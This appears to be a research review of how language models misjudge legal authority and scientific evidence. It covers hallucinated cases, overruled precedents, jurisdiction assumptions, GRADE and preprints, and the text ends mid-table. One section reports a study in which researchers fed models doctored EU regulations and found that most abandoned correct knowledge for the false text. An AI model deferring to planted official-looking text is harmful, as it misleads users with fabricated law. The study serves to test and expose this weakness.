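Dahl and colleagues found that errors rose from the Supreme Court down to the district courts when they pooled the models and the checkable questions. In GPT-4's results alone, the gap between the Supreme Court and the lower courts is usually bigger than the gaps among the lower courts, and there is hardly any pattern for citations. Among Supreme Court cases, most models made far fewer errors on the most heavily cited tenth, and errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions. A ruling like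 Heppner was new, uncited and from a trial court when it appeared, and all three features went with high error rates.

The models were even less accurate about how cases relate to each other, which a lawyer needs to know to work out how later courts have treated a ruling. Dahl and colleagues gave them 5,000 pairs of cases in which one cited the other and asked whether the two agreed. The error rates were between 45 and 50 percent, about the same as random guessing. The researchers also asked for the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled. GPT-4 supplied a year 53 percent of the time and PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 almost never did, but that doesn't necessarily show that it had accurate information about the cases. In a similar test about dissenting opinions, it often avoided accepting the false premise by wrongly stating that a real case or judge did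 not exist.

All four models were also overconfident. To estimate confidence, the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question and counted how many matched the model's main answer. GPT-4 was right more often than PaLM 2, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for PaLM 2. Calibration was worse on questions about lower-court rulings, where the models were also least accurate, so a user who relied on a model's apparent certainty would have been misled most on those questions.

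### Mixing up the order of the courts

A search tool can supply an opinion that a model has forgotten, but the model still has to work out how much authority the opinion carries. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* on commercial products that use retrieval-augmented generation. They wrote 202 legal queries and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not pick questions that made the tools look bad. In spring 2024 they ran the queries through Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and graded the answers by hand.

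Magesh and colleagues found that the three tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, with Westlaw having the highest rate. They used the broader definition of hallucination, which includes citing a source that does not support the claim. These figures cover every kind of false or unsupported statement, so they do not measure how often the tools misjudged authority. But they also found that all the systems, including GPT-4, struggled to follow the order of authority among courts.

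In one example, Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed Millbrook v. United States, a U.S. Supreme Court decision on federal law. Most lawyers would spot the mistake immediately, because no state court can reverse such a decision. The Nebraska court had not even cited Millbrook.

Another of Westlaw's errors is much harder to notice. The case concerned client money that lawyers hold in pooled accounts, and whether using the interest for charity automatically counts as a taking of the clients' property under the Constitution. The tool reported that the Ninth Circuit had held that it does. A three-judge panel had held this, but the court reheard the case en banc and overruled the panel on that issue. The tool described the panel's reasoning correctly but presented it as the full court's holding. Someone who clicked the link and skimmed for the quoted rule could easily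 have concluded that the answer was right.

The tools also attributed the parties' positions to the court. In Bragg v. Linden Research, a dispute over property in the online game Second Life, the judge recounted that the company had announced it would recognise players' intellectual property. The answer from Westlaw's tool was that the court had recognised it. Another of the tool's answers was that an appeals court had found a federal statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected a defendant's argument that it was. Judges spend much of an opinion describing claims they don't accept. Those passages carry no authority, but a search that matches words will find them as readily as the holding.

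The researchers wanted GPT-4's answers to resemble those of the legal tools, so they instructed it, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary". They also told it to cite cases. These instructions are reasonable for counting false statements, but they mean the comparison provides little evidence of how GPT-4 would have conveyed a source's weight by default. Without the instruction on hedging, it might have warned that a ruling came from another circuit, or it might have added so many caveats to a settled rule that the rule seemed uncertain.

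### Reconciling authorities that conflict

Newer systems work as agents that search, read the results and search again before answering. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models this way, all released between February and June 2026. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 open-ended questions about U.S. law, spending about four hours on each. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and had up to three hours per question.

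For each question, the attorneys listed the points that a correct answer must contain, nine on average. An answer passes only if it includes all of them and every source it cites checks out. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, 42.9 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 40.0 percent. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest, 12.6 percent. These figures are from mid-2026, and Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps a live leaderboard for later models.

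This is a strict standard, and most of the answers that failed it still had considerable value. Opus 4.8 earned 85 percent of the available marks. A model with an independent 85 percent chance of making each of nine points would make all nine only about 23 percent of the time ($0.85^9 \approx 0.23$). Opus did much better than that, which suggests that its omissions cluster in certain questions. Still, the omissions were not mostly trivial. Across all thirteen models, answers missed at least one central legal conclusion on 29.5 percent of questions.

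Every model did worse on questions with several competing authorities. The attorneys had marked 116 questions as requiring reconciliation, for example between two lines of cases or between the laws of different states. Models passed 20.4 percent of these, against 29.9 percent of the rest. These questions had slightly shorter marking lists, so longer lists do not explain the gap. After adjusting for the number of points, the number of sources and the area of law, Drozdov and colleagues found the odds of passing about a third lower, though the data are compatible with anything from a halving of the odds to almost no reduction.

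The lowest pass rate within that group, 17.9 percent, was on questions about whether courts agree on a point. A lawyer has to establish this to find out whether a ruling is isolated. There were only 27 such questions, too few to show that they are harder than other kinds of reconciliation.

When the researchers took the tools away and asked for a single answer from memory, Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9 to 8.7 percent, and models lost an average of 22.5 points. Three years after the chatbots Dahl and colleagues tested, models still couldn't do reliable legal research from memory. Most of the improvement depends on looking up and reading the sources.

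### How far to trust the marking

GPT-5.4 marked all the answers in Legal Research Bench, so the scores depend on how accurately it marks. To check it beforehand, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate model judges each mark 341 points in 45 answers to 15 of the questions. GPT-5.4 matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4 percent of the points, while attorneys matched each other on 83.4 percent. The researchers concluded that all three candidates met or exceeded the human baseline.

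The two percentages aren't directly comparable, however, because the model judge was compared with the majority of three attorneys, while the attorneys were compared with each other in pairs. A majority is steadier than an individual and so easier to match. If pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4 percent of the time, all three must have agreed on about 75 percent of the points, and the average attorney must have matched the majority on about 92 percent. The 92 percent is inflated because each attorney's own vote helped determine the majority. On a like-for-like comparison, the model judge is probably about as reliable as one attorney, and the evidence doesn't show that it is better.

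The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86.7 percent of whole answers, the unit used for the headline scores. The human baseline was 87.9 percent. GPT-5.4 was slightly too strict more often than too lenient, so the published pass rates may be a little low. It did not favour OpenAI's models, and agreed with the attorneys least often on those. None of this would explain a best score of 42.9 percent, but it is a reason not to make much of the three-point gap between first and second place, which was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test.

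### Missing that a precedent has lost its force

A precedent from the highest court can be exactly on point and still be worthless because the court later overruled it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise this when given the overruling opinion. They collected 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. Each model received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and was asked questions about it.

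When asked which case or cases an opinion had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 71 percent. The other three models did far worse. Some wrong answers were incomplete. For instance, Payne v. Tennessee (1991) overruled two earlier decisions, but one model named only one, which would leave a reader believing that the other is still binding. Other answers said a case was overruled when the opinion had only mentioned it, so a reader might disregard a precedent that could still be good law.

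The researchers then gave the models both case names and asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 correctly said that it had for 75 percent of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 42 percent. Gemini answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs, even though the text it was given contained the answer. GPT-5 rarely abstained, but it wrongly answered "false" for 55 pairs. Finally, the researchers swapped the names and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. Both models got every pair right.

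Zhang and colleagues infer that the models rely on shallow rules, such as comparing dates, rather than following the legal argument. That is plausible, but the test design allows another explanation. The right answer was always "true" in one version and always "false" in the other, so a model that tends to answer "false" would do badly on the first and well on the second without any reasoning about dates. The pairs also included no cases in which a later court had only criticised or narrowed an earlier ruling, so the test would not penalise a model that treats every critical remark as an overruling.

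The models were less accurate on older cases. GPT-5 identified the overruled case in 82 percent of pairs when the later decision dated from 1954 or after, but in only 35 percent when it dated from before 1882. The oldest group had just 17 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less.

By 2026, models were no longer worse at questions about outdated law than at other legal questions, at least when they ran as agents that could search. In Legal Research Bench, they passed 28.7 percent of the 66 questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law, compared with 27.2 percent of questions overall.

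Laypeople rarely ask about cases by name. They are more likely to ask whether it is true that "the Supreme Court banned school prayer." *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tests systems on claims of this kind. A language model wrote the test's 6,294 short claims from expert summaries of Supreme Court cases. Some claims are accurate, some are subtly false and some are based on rulings that the Court has since overruled. A system has to label each claim as supported, refuted or overruled and name the cases that justify the label.

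Putta and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4o, on 500 of the claims. It chose the right label for 60.0 percent from memory and for 57.4 percent when it could search the open web. Its choice of supporting cases also got slightly worse with search. They explain that the search brought up cases that were only loosely related to the claim or not on the list of 3,299 cases the model had to choose from.

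This result calls for caution because the difference in labels amounts to only 13 claims out of 500. Of the 500 claims, 280 were supported, so answering "supported" every time would have scored 56 percent, and GPT-4o did little better than that in either condition. In Legal Research Bench, tools raised every model's score, usually by a lot. Those models were newer, had a case-law database as well as the web, and could open and read what they found. Together, the two studies suggest that access to rulings helps a great deal when a model reads them carefully, and that a page of search results on its own may not help at all.

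### Trusting text that looks official

Retrieval creates a further problem when the retrieved text is wrong. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, using European Union law, where one legal act often changes the effect of another. A regulation may repeal an older one, correct it, extend it to new situations or make it obsolete. They took 880 pairs of acts from the EU's official database, each pair connected in one of seven such ways, and generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions about the legal consequences. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones.

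Seven models answered the questions under three conditions: with no documents, with the two genuine acts, and with versions of the acts that the researchers had altered to point to a wrong answer. An alteration might change the date on which a rule took effect, the territory it covered or which of two provisions prevailed. The prompt told the models that they could disregard text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. The researchers ran a parallel test with questions from medical licensing exams. The percentages of correct answers were:

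| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, genuine text | EU law, altered text | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

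Random guessing would give 25 percent. Most of the models scored below that with altered text, so the text led them to the wrong answer rather than just confusing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5 percent of the questions correctly with no documents, so in many cases it must have dropped a correct answer in favour of a false document. Changing only a fifth of the text was enough to lower GPT-OSS 20B's score to about 36 percent, from 54 percent with no documents.

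The experiment shows that these models put little weight on their own knowledge when an official-looking text contradicts it, even when they are told they may doubt the text. A lawyer who received a doctored regulation and had no way to look up the real one would often be fooled too, since only someone who already knew the answer could resist.

Molfetta and colleagues also argue that the weakness is worse in law than in medicine, because legal truth depends on authority and medical truth on biology. Their figures support this only in part. The two GPT-OSS models did far better in medicine than in law, and Gemini did slightly better, but the four smaller models did worse. The alterations also differed between the two fields, such as a changed symptom in medicine and a changed date for when a law takes effect, so it is unclear whether they were equally misleading.

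The researchers also report that larger models defer more to false authority. One of their measures is a "citation sycophancy index", on which a low score indicates more deference. Writing $G$ for accuracy with genuine text and $A$ for accuracy with altered text, it is

$$\mathrm{CSI} = 1 - \frac{G - A}{1 - A} = \frac{1 - G}{1 - A}.$$

In the right-hand form, the index is the error rate with genuine text divided by the error rate with altered text. A model can therefore get a worse score just by making fewer mistakes with genuine documents. GPT-OSS 120B scores 0.09 and Llama-3.1 8B scores 0.47, and much of that gap comes from Llama's poor use of genuine documents. Llama did handle altered text better in law. But models of the same family, which differ mainly in size, show little sign of a trend with size. Accuracy with altered text barely changes from GPT-OSS 20B to 120B and rises a little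 from Qwen-3 4B to 8B.

In practice, few people doctor regulations, and a search is far more likely to return an overstated headline like the one about Heppner. The experiment didn't test how models treat commentary, but its results suggest that a model is unlikely to correct such a headline on its own, especially if the ruling is recent and barely covered in its training data.

### Assuming the wrong country's law

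A ruling's weight depends on where the user's dispute would be heard, and users often don't mention where they are. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, examined how models respond when the location is missing. They wrote 60 short prompts on topics such as tax, unemployment insurance and freedom of expression, without naming a country. They tested four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones, giving each model every prompt in English and in Chinese under three different instructions, for a total of 2,520 responses. An annotator who could not see which model had written a response recorded which country's rules it assumed.

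With no added instruction, the models were often fairly careful in English. Those from American developers assumed U.S. law in 29 percent of their English responses, and in most of the others they compared several countries or stayed general. In Chinese, the same models assumed Chinese law 43 percent of the time. Models made these assumptions much more often when instructed to give only one answer. Across all seven models, 74.5 percent of English responses then assumed U.S. law and 53.3 percent of Chinese responses assumed Chinese law. The direction was the same for every model, wherever its developer was based.

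If a Chinese speaker in Ohio asks about unemployment insurance, the model may give her a fluent and accurate account of rules that don't apply to her, in effect treating a foreign source as binding.

The prompts were bare phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", while real users usually give more context, sometimes including their location. Wang and Suresh also looked only at countries. They did not test whether a chatbot assumes California law when someone in Texas asks about a lease, or reports a Ninth Circuit rule to someone in the Second Circuit. The effect of the single-answer instruction probably carries over to other settings, because developers and users often ask for direct answers, and a model can only answer an underspecified legal question directly by picking a jurisdiction.

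### Whether a weak source is described as weak

In most of these tests, a model's score depends mainly on whether it finds the right authority or correctly states what it contains. Very little of the score depends on whether the answer tells the reader how far that authority settles the legal question.

Part of the reason is the choice of sources. Zhang and colleagues and Putta and colleagues used only Supreme Court decisions, which all have the same rank. The EU acts in the study by Molfetta and colleagues either apply or don't. A model tested on these sources can mistake law that no longer applies for current law, but it has no chance to present one trial judge's opinion as a national rule. None of the three labels in CaseFacts fits a claim that a single district court has accepted and others haven't yet considered.

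Legal Research Bench includes rulings of every rank, but it is limited to questions on which attorneys could agree on an objective answer. Some marking points may reward a model for reporting that courts are split. The published scores don't separate those points from the others, so they can't show how often a model with the right cases gave them the wrong weight.

Magesh and colleagues came closest to testing for overstatement. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it relied on an inapplicable source, which would cover an answer that cited Kadrey as the governing rule in New York. But they graded partly correct answers as correct. Suppose a tool told the New York novelist, "In Kadrey v. Meta, a federal court held that training a language model on books was fair use." The case is real and the sentence describes its outcome accurately, so a grader applying their definitions could reasonably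 mark it correct, even though it leaves out everything that limits the ruling.

The studies give even less attention to models that understate a ruling's authority. The trick question about overrulings that never happened is a partial test, since a model that accepts the premise treats a valid precedent as overruled. None of the studies tests whether a model presents a binding appeals court decision as one view among several.

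The studies also score caution inconsistently. Dahl and colleagues did not count declining to answer as an error, Magesh and colleagues classed a refusal as incomplete, and Zhang and colleagues marked "unknown" as wrong. None of these rules distinguishes doubt about the model's own memory from an accurate report that a ruling settles very little. Drozdov and colleagues leave the question of when agents should express uncertainty to future work. To score whether a model expresses uncertainty appropriately, graders would need an answer key that records both what each source held and how far it settles the question in the user's own court.

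## Ranking a single study, a preprint or a review

A study has no rank to look up, so a model has to examine the research itself. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether probiotics will prevent diarrhoea in a seven-year-old who has just started antibiotics, and a search brings up one trial in which they did. Before relying on that trial, a model should check the following, in this order:

1. What kind of study is it? In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In an observational study, patients or doctors choose, and the people who choose a treatment may have been healthier to begin with.
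2. How many people took part, and how many of them had the outcome?
3. What could have biased the result? Patients may have known which treatment they were getting, or many may have dropped out.
4. Has an independent group repeated the study and got the same result?
5. Does a systematic review cover the question? If so, it should normally replace the single study as the main source.
6. Did the study pass peer review, and has anyone corrected or retracted it since?
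7. Do the people in the study resemble the person asking?

A systematic review does cover probiotics, and *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) uses its results as an example for authors at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. In seven studies of children under five, probiotics lowered the rate of diarrhoea from 22.3 to 8.9 percent. In four studies of older children, the rate fell only from 11.2 to 9 percent, and the data were also compatible with a small increase. This parent would therefore expect too much from probiotics if they relied on a trial in toddlers, even a well-run one.

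### The arithmetic of one positive result

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed how to estimate the chance that a positive finding is true. His model needs three numbers. The prior, $\pi$, is the share of hypotheses of this kind that are true before anyone tests them. Power, $1-\beta$, is the probability that a study detects an effect that really exists, and it rises with the size of the study and of the effect. The false-positive rate, $\alpha$, is the probability of a positive result when there is no effect, and by convention it is 5 percent. If nothing biases the study, the probability that a positive finding is true is

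$$P = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\pi}{(1-\beta)\,\pi + \alpha\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, a prior of 10 percent, studies with 80 percent power detect 80 of them. They also produce false positives for 5 percent of the 900 false hypotheses, which is 45, so 80 of the 125 positive findings are true, or 64 percent. At 20 percent power, only 20 of 65 positive findings are true, or 31 percent. A positive result from a small study therefore deserves less trust, though many researchers think that power stops mattering once a result is significant, a misconception that *The N-Pact Factor* discusses.

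A second independent positive study at 80 percent power raises the probability from 0.64 to about 0.97. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, which is 16 at 80 percent power and 4 at 20 percent. Two positive studies at 20 percent power therefore raise the odds as much as one at 80 percent. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends the model to replications and warns that several underpowered studies can agree and still leave the probability low.

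All of this assumes no bias. Ioannidis represents bias by $u$, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for instance because they tried several outcomes and kept the best one. In the formula, $1-\beta$ becomes $1-\beta+u\beta$, and $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha+u(1-\alpha)$. With a prior of 10 percent, a bias of 10 percent has a large effect:

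| Positive results | No bias | $u$ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One study, 20% power | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| One study, 80% power | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Two studies, 20% power | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Two studies, 80% power | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The bottom two rows apply only if bias affects each study independently. If the second team copies a flaw in the first team's method, its result adds less evidence.

Unreported negative results also affect how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Suppose ten teams test the same hypothesis at 80 percent power, and a reader learns only that at least one of them got a positive result. The probability that the hypothesis is true is then 0.22, because any of the ten tests could have produced a false positive. Moonesinghe and colleagues calculate that, with prior odds of one to ten, three positive studies out of ten are enough for a probability above 70 percent, but six are needed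 out of fifty. A model that reports "three studies found an effect" therefore needs the total number of studies that looked for one.

The prior matters most and is usually a guess. Ioannidis describes a search through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. At 60 percent power, a variant that just passes the 5 percent threshold has about a 0.12 percent chance of being a real cause. If a treatment has an even chance of working, a positive result from a large trial has a 94 percent chance of being true without bias and an 85 percent chance with $u$ at 0.10.

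Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are common but called the argument partly circular, since the model's assumptions keep any study from providing more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his examples ran from 0.1 to 85 percent and that his equations accept any significance threshold. With a 10 percent prior and 80 percent power, a positive result at a 0.5 percent threshold is true with probability 0.95 instead of 0.64, though keeping that power takes more participants. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* covers another simplification, that the model treats every hypothesis as true or false. Real effects come in all sizes, and a treatment can work too weakly to be worth taking.

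Large replication projects suggest that the concern is justified, at least in some fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers attempts to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The replications found a significant result in the same direction for 151 claims, or 55 percent. Thirteen definitions of success gave rates from 29 to 75 percent. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect effects as large as those originally reported, so small samples can't explain most of the failures. Some of the effects may still be real but much smaller than first reported.

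### Grading a whole body of evidence

Reviewers in medicine usually rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. It rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Each grade covers all the evidence on one outcome, so a treatment can have several grades. In one of Schünemann and colleagues' examples, there is high certainty that compression stockings prevent symptomless blood clots on long flights but low certainty that they reduce swelling.

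Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from non-randomised studies normally starts with a low one. Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem. Each usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious.

| Reason to lower the grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies | In the one usable study of surgery for slipped discs, the surgeon rated the results without blinding |
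| Inconsistency: results differ and nobody can explain why | Estimates of how much probiotics shorten diarrhoea vary widely between studies |
| Indirectness: the people, treatment or outcome differ from those in the question | Most trials of a heart treatment enrolled people with diabetes, but the question is about everyone |
| Imprecision: too few people or events | The range for probiotics in older children includes both benefit and harm |
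| Publication bias: unfavourable results are probably missing | Fourteen small trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, mostly with heavy industry involvement, showed large benefits |

Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues advise judging imprecision by whether the confidence interval crosses the smallest difference that would matter to patients. This is more useful than checking for statistical significance, because a tiny benefit can be statistically significant while an important one is not.

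*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much biased trials can exaggerate a benefit. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, three trials at low risk of bias, with 1,288 patients, found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by one day. Six trials at high risk, with 359 patients, found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the grade for bias. A model that found only one of the six high-risk trials could quote it accurately and still overstate the benefit by several days.

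Publication bias is harder to spot because someone reading the journals can't see which studies are missing. Guyatt and colleagues describe what happened to 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 others, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone who read only the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, while the FDA counted 38 out of 74.

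Reviewers can also raise the grade of sound non-randomised studies. If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, they consider adding one level, and if it changes the risk more than fivefold, they consider adding two, because hidden differences between the groups seldom produce such large effects. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which justifies one extra level. A dose-response pattern, in which more of the cause brings more of the effect, can also raise the grade, but it can mislead. Several studies once found such a pattern for coffee and pancreatic cancer because heavier smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the real cause. Reviewers can also raise the grade if any remaining bias would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

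GRADE leaves room for judgement. Guyatt and colleagues cite one review team that classed a trial as high-risk if it had a single flaw and another that required three flaws out of eight, so two careful teams could grade the same evidence differently. A model that reports a grade should also give the reviewers' reason for it, if it can find one.

Textbooks often teach a simpler ranking, a pyramid with case reports near the bottom, observational studies above them, then randomised trials, and systematic reviews at the top. Murad, Asi and colleagues (2016), in *New evidence pyramid*, give examples of how it misleads. A review of five randomised trials of strict blood-sugar control in hospital patients found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a range of 0.72 to 1.25. Most of the trials had weak safeguards against bias, and the range includes both a large benefit and a large harm. As of 2016,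 no randomised trial had compared hip replacement with non-surgical treatment for disabling arthritis, yet doctors were justifiably sure that the operation helped.

Murad and colleagues also remove systematic reviews from the top, because a review can't be better than the studies in it. One review combined 112 sets of surgical case reports on tears of the aorta. Patients who had repairs through a blood vessel died less often than those who had open surgery or no operation, but nobody had assigned the treatments at random, so some groups may have had sicker patients than others. Readers therefore can't judge the strength of a finding only from the words "a systematic review found". Models seem prone to overrating weak evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models and found that all of them trusted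 low-quality findings too much.

### Preprints and peer review

Most medical preprints later appear in a journal with the same conclusion. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,399 preprints first posted in September 2020 on medRxiv, a server for health research. Within two years, journals had published 77 percent of them. The researchers compared 547 preprints of clinical studies with their journal versions, and the interpretation was the same in 96.2 percent of pairs. The main numerical results matched exactly in 81.1 percent of the pairs that reported them, and most mismatches did not change the direction or significance of the effect.

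Conclusions changed more often early in the pandemic. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared 184 preprints with their published versions and found major changes to the conclusions in 17.2 percent of abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2 percent of the others. Only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. In *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, the abstract's conclusion changed in 24 percent of 139 treatment studies with more than one version, including changes between successive drafts of a preprint. In *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, more than half of 119 trials differed substantially in some way between preprint and journal, but only two differed in their conclusion. Before citing a preprint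 about a treatment, a model should therefore look for a later version.

Comparing preprints with their journal versions leaves out the preprints that no journal published, which probably include many of the worst. But some preprints may have no linked journal version because their authors moved on to other work, and others may have been published without a link to the preprint. Badalova, Sienkiewicz and Mayr (2026), in *PreprintToPaper dataset*, traced 145,517 preprints on bioRxiv, a biology server. They found a linked journal article for 62 percent and a possible but unlinked one for another 13 percent. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that a paper failed peer review, and a search for its title may turn up the published version. A preprint may also be too recent to have been published. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, which covers many servers, puts the share published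 after one year at 22 to 32 percent.

In physics, mathematics and much of computer science, including machine learning, a preprint is the normal way to announce a result. *The academic impact of Open Science* dates the practice in physics to the arXiv server, founded in 1991, and cites an average wait of 16.3 months between preprint and journal article in three branches of mathematics. A model that ignored mathematics preprints would be more than a year behind. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. It is accepted because other mathematicians spent years checking it.

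Peer reviewers rarely rerun an analysis or inspect the raw data, and *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* warns that the "peer reviewed" label does not make a finding reliable. A lack of peer review is a reason to look harder at a study's methods, but the study's size, design and replication are much more informative.

### When a journal withdraws a study

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The study had passed peer review, and the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. But Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, would not let independent reviewers examine them, and three of the four authors retracted the paper within two weeks.

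A retracted study no longer counts as evidence, but its retraction does not prove the opposite claim. The Surgisphere retraction was not evidence that hydroxychloroquine worked, and randomised trials later found no benefit for patients in hospital. A systematic review that included the withdrawn data may also need recalculating.

A corrected paper should lose only as much weight as the error warrants. A misspelt name doesn't affect the finding, but a mistake in the main result may undermine most of it. A journal may also publish an expression of concern while an investigation is under way, which is a good reason not to rely on the paper yet.

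Copies of a retracted paper stay online, often without a notice, and a model may have learned the paper's claims in training. The model therefore has to check the paper's current status, either on the journal's page or in Crossref's free database of retractions. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, took over the database from the website Retraction Watch in 2023.

### When one study is enough

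In June 2020, a month after the *Lancet* paper, British researchers running the RECOVERY trial posted a preprint on dexamethasone, a steroid. They had randomly assigned more than 6,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 to the drug or to usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29 percent of those who got the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41 percent of those who got usual care. This was a single study that had not yet passed peer review, but it was large and randomised, and death is hard to misjudge. British hospitals were right to adopt the drug before the journal version appeared. Patients who did not need oxygen got no benefit, so saying "dexamethasone treats COVID-19" without that limit would overstate the result.

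A study without a comparison group can occasionally provide high-certainty evidence. Guyatt and colleagues describe one that followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and counted hospital admissions within 30 days. It found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. The study is high-certainty evidence of the procedure's risk because these events are so rare in people who have not had it. More studies would not change the estimates much, although a hospital with less experienced doctors might have higher rates.

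Drug regulators have also become more willing to rely on one trial. After Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, the FDA normally asked for two trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, by Makary, the agency's commissioner, and Prasad, the head of its centre for biologics, announced that one would do by default if other evidence supported it. The agency then drafted guidance that appears to accept one trial in more circumstances, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

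Jeff Allen, who heads the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, told STAT that having two independent trials "obviously increases your confidence". He is right by the formula above, but the gain depends on the prior. For a drug with an even chance of working, and $u$ at 0.10, a second positive trial raises the probability that it works from 0.85 to 0.97. Strong supporting evidence can provide some of the same gain by raising the prior before the trial starts. Prasad and Makary accept a wide range of such evidence, from animal models to a second full trial, and these are not equally convincing. A model therefore shouldn't take "FDA-approved" to mean that two trials succeeded.

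A mathematical proof needs no replication in the statistical sense, because anyone who follows a valid proof reaches the same conclusion. The risk is an error that readers miss. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof in a formal language so that software could check every step. They finished in 2014.

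A computer-checked proof settles its theorem even if it is a day old and has a single author. Anyone citing it should still confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in words and that the proof has no gaps or extra assumptions. Proof-checking software can list these assumptions, so checking them is much quicker than refereeing the whole argument.

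## How models misstate the strength of scientific evidence

A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. When asked to summarise the abstract, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That sentence leaves out the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo. A doctor who relied on it would think the trial had shown more than it did, even though nothing in the sentence is plainly false.

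### Conclusions broader than the study's

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The summaries covered 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers classed a conclusion as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category of people or things, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

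Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts had one when the researchers simply asked for a summary, when they told the model to work step by step, and when they told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
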